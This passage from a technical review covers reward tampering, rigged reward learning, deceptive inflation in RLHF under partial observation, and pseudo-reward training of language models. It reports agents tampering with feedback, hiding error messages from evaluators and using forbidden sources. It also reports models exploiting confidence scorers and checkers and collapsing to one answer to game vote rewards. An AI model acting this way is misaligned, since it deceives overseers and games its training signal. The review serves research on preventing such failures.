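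E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

where π(k|s) is the probability of choosing k in s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The second term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. What remains is the adjustment the agent would make if nobody could tamper with anything.

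Uesato and colleagues also prove that a version of Q-learning learns the right differences between the values of actions. The algorithm has to correct for asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the agent can end up tampering.

They tested these methods in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing a block. The "approval" came from a network that was trained on the true rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering.

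| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to myopic approval. A myopic agent doesn't go looking for the blocks, though it tampers if it comes across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. It changed the policy-gradient agents' return by only 0.3, which could be due to variation between runs. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector to ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, since that agent still tampered in 84% of episodes.

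Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about errors is too strong for many real settings. It fails if taking an action raises the feedback specifically for questions about that action. For example, a robot that persuaded its owner that knocking the display was useful would get higher approval whenever it asked about doing so. Approval may also be harder to give when the supervisor has to imagine what an action would have done. *MONA* (2025) proposes combining myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval to counter reward hacking that takes several steps.

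### Steering the lesson towards an easy goal

An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can influence which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and success as a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's, because banking is easier to do well in.

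If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10, and asking the father to a reward of 1. If asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, so the child gives up reward for certain in order to end up with the easier goal.

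Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. It is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent's experience can only reveal it:

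P(R | h) = ∑ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The sum is over the possible environments μ, and h is everything the agent has done and seen. The child's beliefs about the parents decide which properties hold:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
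| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother prefers banking and the father medicine | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the second row, the child can't make "banker" more likely. But if the parents in fact disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the goal, so the answer doesn't reveal a goal that was already settled.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded if white wins, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

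As a partial converse, Armstrong and colleagues can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments and some strange reward functions. In the example of the coin-toss parents, if both would answer "banker", the constructed reward function is 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is the average of the two. When the mother answers "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker's reward function. The equivalence doesn't make the learned goal one that anybody intended.

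Designers can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written on a note in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what that person would have written.

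In a test on a small grid, the default policy was to ask the mother. When both parents were certain to answer "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. It remained undecided between the two careers and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it earned −0.1, while the agent with the default-based goal earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Judged by the mother's answer, it earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for the other agent. This second comparison favours the default-based agent, since only the choice of default made the mother's answer the correct one.

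Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers who want to rule out rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. People's preferences may also change. For this case, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a reward uninfluenceable if, under every policy, it changes over time just as it would if the agent did nothing.

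### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The agent can also affect what a human evaluator sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's comparisons. In their setting, the agent sees everything, but the evaluators see only some of what it did. They form a belief about the rest and prefer the episode with the higher expected return under that belief.

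Standard RLHF ignores this gap, so the agent learns to maximise J_obs, the return that the evaluator would attribute to its behaviour, instead of the true return J. For any policy,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its episodes and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate them. Suppose one policy looks best but isn't, while the truly best policy doesn't look best. The first then has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

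Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true return to avoid being underestimated. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Their theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

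In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −2 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. By default, the log shows failures but stays empty after a success. The agent can also write a long log that proves its success, but reading it reduces the evaluator's payoff by 1. An evaluator who finds an empty log must guess whether the agent succeeded or never tried. The table shows how each policy looks to an evaluator who assumes success 90% of the time and to one who assumes it 10% of the time.

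| Policy | True return | Looks to the trusting evaluator | Looks to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The agent learns to do nothing under the trusting evaluator and to write long logs under the suspicious one, and neither is the best policy. In a second example, the agent can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of empty logs.

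An evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, because they would know how often an empty log meant success. But real evaluators don't know the policy, and it changes during training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that when they rewarded three language models mainly for correct final answers, the models' use of a forbidden source rose from under 1% of questions to nearly 100%.

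### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the designers know what evaluators believe after each observation, they can take those beliefs into account when interpreting the feedback. Suppose two episodes, with returns x and y, could each produce an empty log, and an evaluator who sees an empty log considers the first episode 90% likely. The designers can then infer 0.9x + 0.1y from the evaluator's choices, up to a constant that is the same for all episodes, but not x and y separately. Other observations provide more equations, as do states shared between episodes, because a state must have the same reward in each.

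Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines every return, up to that constant, if and only if every non-zero change to the returns that a change in the reward function could produce has a non-zero average under at least one of the evaluator's beliefs. The software example with the long log meets this condition. The example with hidden errors doesn't, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. Even designers who know the evaluator's beliefs perfectly therefore can't use the feedback to rule out a reward function that gives an enormous bonus for suppressing those messages.

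In four simulated cases, standard RLHF always learned the wrong policy, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs learned the right policy in three of them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the reward ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

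Nobody forms beliefs about every possible sequence of states, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people judge an episode by a few features. Suppose the watering robot's owner cares about how well the plant was watered, with weight a, and how much water was spilled, with weight b. Wet leaves lead the owner to believe in feature strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, and a wet tray in strengths of 0.5 and 0.5. If the owner rates the first sight 0.6 and the second 0, then

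0.8a + 0.2b = 0.6 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 0

so a = 1 and b = −1. The robot can now score any episode from its actual features, including episodes that the owner would misjudge. If the second sight had suggested strengths of 0.4 and 0.1, its equation would only have repeated the first. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the feature strengths that the owner believes in after the various observations.

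Lang and Forré prove that the designers don't need the owner's exact list of features if they have a model that can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model can, and that leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large neural network, but they haven't tested this.

Evaluators' beliefs about the agent can also change. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing what people believed about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviours they preferred from it. A model of the evaluator could therefore become outdated as the agent improves or its reputation changes.

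An evaluator who sees everything the agent did may still not know what the consequences will be. For example, an owner who watches the agent water an orchid may not know whether the plant will be alive next month. *RLHS* (2025) argues that this uncertainty can misdirect RLHF in the same way as a partial view of the agent's past behaviour, and proposes showing evaluators a simulation of what happens next before they give feedback.

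## Training language models with few or no reward labels

For some tasks, a program can replace the human evaluator. If a mathematics problem has a reference answer, for example, a few lines of code can check whether a language model's answer matches it. Training a model with such checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### Rewards from checkable answers

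In RLVR, the question is the state and the model's whole written response is the action. The true reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Like interaction-grounded learning, this is a contextual bandit problem. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to the same question.
2. Check each final answer and give it a reward of 1 or 0.
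3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make responses with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

If two of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25. Before the division, each right response scores 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

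Many questions have no checker. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that mathematics requires reference solutions written by experts, and that programming tasks require thorough tests and an environment to run them in. Open-ended tasks may have no single answer to compare with. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) also mentions questions that nobody can yet answer. Without a checker, the model receives ⊥, and researchers have tried to replace the missing reward with pseudo-rewards computed from the model's own output.

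### A vote among the model's own answers

The best-known pseudo-reward comes from *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For each question, the method samples 64 responses and takes the most common final answer as the label. It then trains on 32 of the responses, giving a reward of 1 to those whose final answer matches the label and 0 to the rest.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of five samples is right with probability

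p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If each sample is correct with probability 60%, a majority vote over five independent samples is correct about 68% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each sample is correct with probability 40%, to about 32%. With 101 samples, the vote's accuracy becomes about 98% in the first case and 2% in the second. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common among the samples.

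More samples give a better estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but they don't correct a mistaken belief, which acts like an error fixed for each state. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the error in a majority vote into chance variation, which shrinks as the number of samples grows, and a bias that generally can't be identified without outside supervision. According to a proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), training on vote rewards drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

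Zuo and colleagues trained models on each benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
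| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well when trained on MATH-500 with votes as labels as it did in a control run with the true answers. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model had not just learned a fixed answer to each training question.

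The method needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out voting on essays. It also works poorly when a question has several right answers, because rewarding only the most common one discourages the others. *MS-TTRL* (2026) tries to keep the variety of answers.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Zuo and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ended with an accuracy on AMC more than 20 points above that of its initial votes. If the votes had only made the model repeat its most common answers, its accuracy could not have risen above that initial level.

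Part of their explanation is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. On AIME 2024, the vote initially chose the right label for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

This figure can be high even when the vote rewards only wrong answers. Suppose 5 of 100 responses are right, 17 share one wrong answer, and the other 78 are scattered among different wrong answers. The vote gives a reward of 1 to the 17 and 0 to the rest. Its rewards are correct only for the 78, so it is 78% accurate, but every response it rewards is wrong. Giving 0 to all the responses would be 95% accurate but would teach the model nothing.

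*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a more convincing explanation. Each update combines the adjustments from a batch of questions, and these adjustments all change the same parameters. In the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but errors on many questions can do harm if they push the parameters in the same direction.

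Random errors don't. If each reward r is flipped with probability ε, its expected value becomes

r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average. The expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% of rewards (ε = 0.3) reduces it to 40% of its original size.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. In the table, 1 means the expected update points in the same direction as the update from true rewards, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative number means the expected update points away from the true-reward update. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

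| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True rewards, flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Flipping labels by length marked the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right, so every question added the same bias towards short answers. Independent errors cancel across questions, as they do across pots with the moisture sensors, but a shared bias remains.

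Training on the other questions can correct for a wrong majority vote. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Updating the model on the majority votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

True labels still worked better. Twenty steps of training with votes raised the accuracy of that model's majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true labels raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to do worst on widely shared misconceptions and when training repeats the same questions many times, since the errors can then add up.

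### Confidence as a reward

A vote requires final answers that match exactly. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with Intuitor, a method that rewards a response for the confidence with which the model wrote it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability p_j to every token j in its vocabulary V. Its *self-certainty* at that step is

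−(1/|V|) ∑ ln(|V| p_j)

and the reward is the average over all the steps in the response. This measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right, so the method works only to the extent that the model is more confident when it is right.

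Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three rewards. They tested mathematics with GSM8K and MATH500, and programming, which was not part of the training, with LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
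| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with self-certainty as the reward gave slightly worse results in mathematics than training with true answers, but better results in programming. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because self-certainty rewards the whole response and not only the final answer. Responses also became longer, and the model began to reason in words before writing code.

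In a further test, a fixed copy of the original model supplied the confidence scores. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. The copy assigned very high confidence to this extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training supplied the scores itself.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

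All of these gains need a control with an uninformative reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran several. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five rewards:

| Reward of 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
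| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards set by coin toss produced nearly four-fifths of the gain that rewards set by vote did, so in this experiment at most a small part of the gain from voting came from information about which answers were right.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse. When Shao and colleagues tried test-time training with votes on ten models, it worked consistently for the Qwen models but often failed for the others. This conflicts with the 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500.

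In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has changed by a set fraction. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the pushing stops. A token with a probability of 90% would reach the limit at 108%, but probabilities can't exceed 100%, so clipping never limits its rise. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but clipping removes more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, which biases the model towards what it already tends to do.

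Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, though it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, an increase to 90% would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy, so the model must have improved in other ways too. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one. With clipping turned off, random rewards no longer improved accuracy reliably, although it rose or fell by chance in individual runs.

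*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains from spurious rewards to benchmark contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could do this at all on a newer set of problems. Spurious rewards may therefore help the model recall answers it has already seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for a switch to recalling these answers.

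Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence that spurious gains don't carry over to every task, but it doesn't prove that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500. Long sums differ from competition problems in ways other than being new, and the habits that random rewards strengthen may be less useful for long sums.

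Some of the gains may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply reduced the untrained Qwen model's scores, and that much of the apparent improvement only restored what the model could do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the untrained one when the untrained one is given a few worked examples.

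However, memory of the benchmark can't fully explain these gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts with an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens. The model's accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best case. The prompts and rewards contained no mathematics to learn, so training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

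*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also describes an argument that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models of any family can gain from random rewards. It treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

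A better test uses new questions and several model families. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data cutoff, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained clearly more from true rewards than from the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Collapse under long training

The early gains from pseudo-rewards often don't last. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult mathematics problems, using votes as the reward. For the first few hundred steps, the model's accuracy on other tests rose as quickly as it did with true labels. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about three-quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with true labels, and then collapsed. The vote reward jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

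This behaviour maximises the reward the model was given. If 70% of a model's responses match the majority answer, its average reward is 0.7. If a model always answers "1", every response matches the majority and its average reward is 1.

The same thing happened to the answers in a test with only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, but accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon gave the same answer every time it attempted each question, after which the rewards were equal and training had no further effect. In a large dataset, there are always more questions on which the model's answers still differ, so training continues to push it toward a shortcut.

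They tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so true labels for 1% of the questions were enough to choose when to stop.
- **Fixed labels.** Taking the votes once, from the original model, made training much more stable and did about as well.
- **Easier questions.** Training on the third of the questions with the strongest agreement delayed the collapse and came close to the results of true labels on the full dataset.

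Fixed labels prevented collapse here, while a fixed confidence scorer caused it in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A fixed scorer can overrate any text the model might write, and the model can exploit those errors, whereas matching a fixed label requires one particular answer to each question. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh votes, captured much less of the update that true labels produce.

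Collapse also occurs with rewards other than votes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares many rewards based on agreement or confidence and finds the same rise and fall with all of them. These rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps only if those preferences are mostly right. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model than on the training settings.

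*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also casts doubt on whether an up-to-date confidence score is safe. Among the models it trained for long periods, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable when rewarded by votes, and even it collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded by self-certainty. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by comparing the confidence of different responses and using only some of the results.

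In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed while training on mathematics with confidence rewards also got worse at programming and general knowledge. Models that collapsed with voting rewards did about as well on these other tasks as before, perhaps because voting rewards depend only on the final answer, while confidence rewards affect every token.

### Extending a few true labels

A designer can use a small number of true labels to estimate how often the vote is right, as well as to decide when to stop. Suppose the designer picks 100 of 10,000 questions at random, obtains their answers and finds that the vote is right on 70. The vote is then probably right on between 61% and 79% of all the questions. This estimate doesn't show which votes are wrong, and it depends on the random choice, since 100 easy questions would make the vote look too accurate.

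Semi-supervised RLVR trains on labelled and unlabelled questions together. *TraPO* (2025) rewards correct answers on labelled questions and uses pseudo-rewards on the rest. With labels for 10% of the data, it comes close to the performance of fully supervised training. The labels discourage the model from drifting towards giving the same answer to everything, because it would lose reward on the labelled questions.

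The method assumes that what the model learns from labelled questions also improves its answers to unlabelled ones. If all the labelled questions are about algebra, they will reveal a general collapse but may not correct a mistaken rule in probability.

In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods of this kind for not using most of the useful unlabelled questions. Their method did better with 10% of the labels than fully supervised training did with all of them. The full set of labels contains at least as much information as 10% of it, so the result must partly reflect differences in how the two methods train.

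Designers can also choose which questions to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) looks for the unlabelled questions whose true answers would be most useful, then combines those answers with pseudo-labels for the rest. A label is most useful where it would change what the model learns, and the same is true of obtaining the reward for a recorded step.

Another approach is to learn what a correct solution looks like. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples to judge whether a model's reasoning is valid. It discards the uncertain judgements and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning judged valid. The resulting accuracy was comparable to that from training with 10 to 15 times as many labels. The method assumes that valid reasoning has the same recognisable features on labelled and unlabelled questions, and that the classifier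 is uncertain when those features differ. The classifier may instead be confidently wrong, as ensembles of reward models can be.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Often the labelled and unlabelled questions differ in a predictable way, because people can answer the easy ones and not the hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) measures how much this matters with the ratio

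(easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, hard data or no data. If a model scores 40% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 56% after training on easy ones, the ratio is 0.8. The measured ratios were between 0.7 and 1. Easy data can even be the better choice, because people can label more of it and make fewer mistakes.

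*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains reward models on easy problems and uses them to score a model's solutions to hard ones. The scores are used both to choose among solutions and as the reward in reinforcement learning. In one case, according to Shafayat and colleagues, the reward model learned from levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset, and the trained model solved problems from levels 4 and 5. Some of these reward models judge the final answer, and others judge each step.

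A reward model trained on easy problems could plausibly judge solutions to hard ones by scoring each step, since the steps in a long proof may be no harder than those in a short one. This assumes that mistakes look the same in both. If hard problems need techniques that the easy ones never use, the assumption fails and the reward model overgeneralises, like the one that had never seen the penalty for watering a cactus.

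Shafayat and colleagues used agreement among a model's answers to identify easy questions. This requires no labels, but it adds the assumption that agreement means a question is easy. The answers may also agree because the model consistently makes the same mistake.

### Checkers with known error rates

Even questions that have a checker may get the wrong reward. A program may reject a right answer because it is written in an unexpected form, or accept a wrong program that happens to pass the tests. If the error rates are known, designers can correct for them, as *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* did for rewards that flip at random. Let f be the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and m the share of right responses that it rejects. The corrected reward is

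(checker's reward − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose a wrong response is accepted with probability f = 0.1 and a right one is rejected with probability m = 0.2. An accepted response then gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a right response and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one, which are the correct values.

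The correction matters less than this suggests if the algorithm subtracts each group's average reward. When the error rates are the same for every question, the errors multiply the expected update by a factor, 0.7 in this example, without changing its direction. Correction is more useful when the rates vary by subject. If the factor is 0.8 for algebra and 0.2 for geometry, an uncorrected algorithm gives a geometry question only a quarter of the weight of an algebra question. To fix this, designers need true labels from both subjects, because they can't infer the error rates for geometry from those for algebra.

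The formula also assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong response to a question. Suppose instead that it accepts only the 10% that end with a certain phrase. The overall error rate is still 10%, but a wrong response with that phrase always earns 1.29, more than a right answer earns on average. As training makes the phrase more common, the error rate used in the formula also becomes too low.

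Whether a model exploits such a loophole depends partly on the model. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce the triggering text can't exploit it. The paper also reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its checker even after researchers had primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size.
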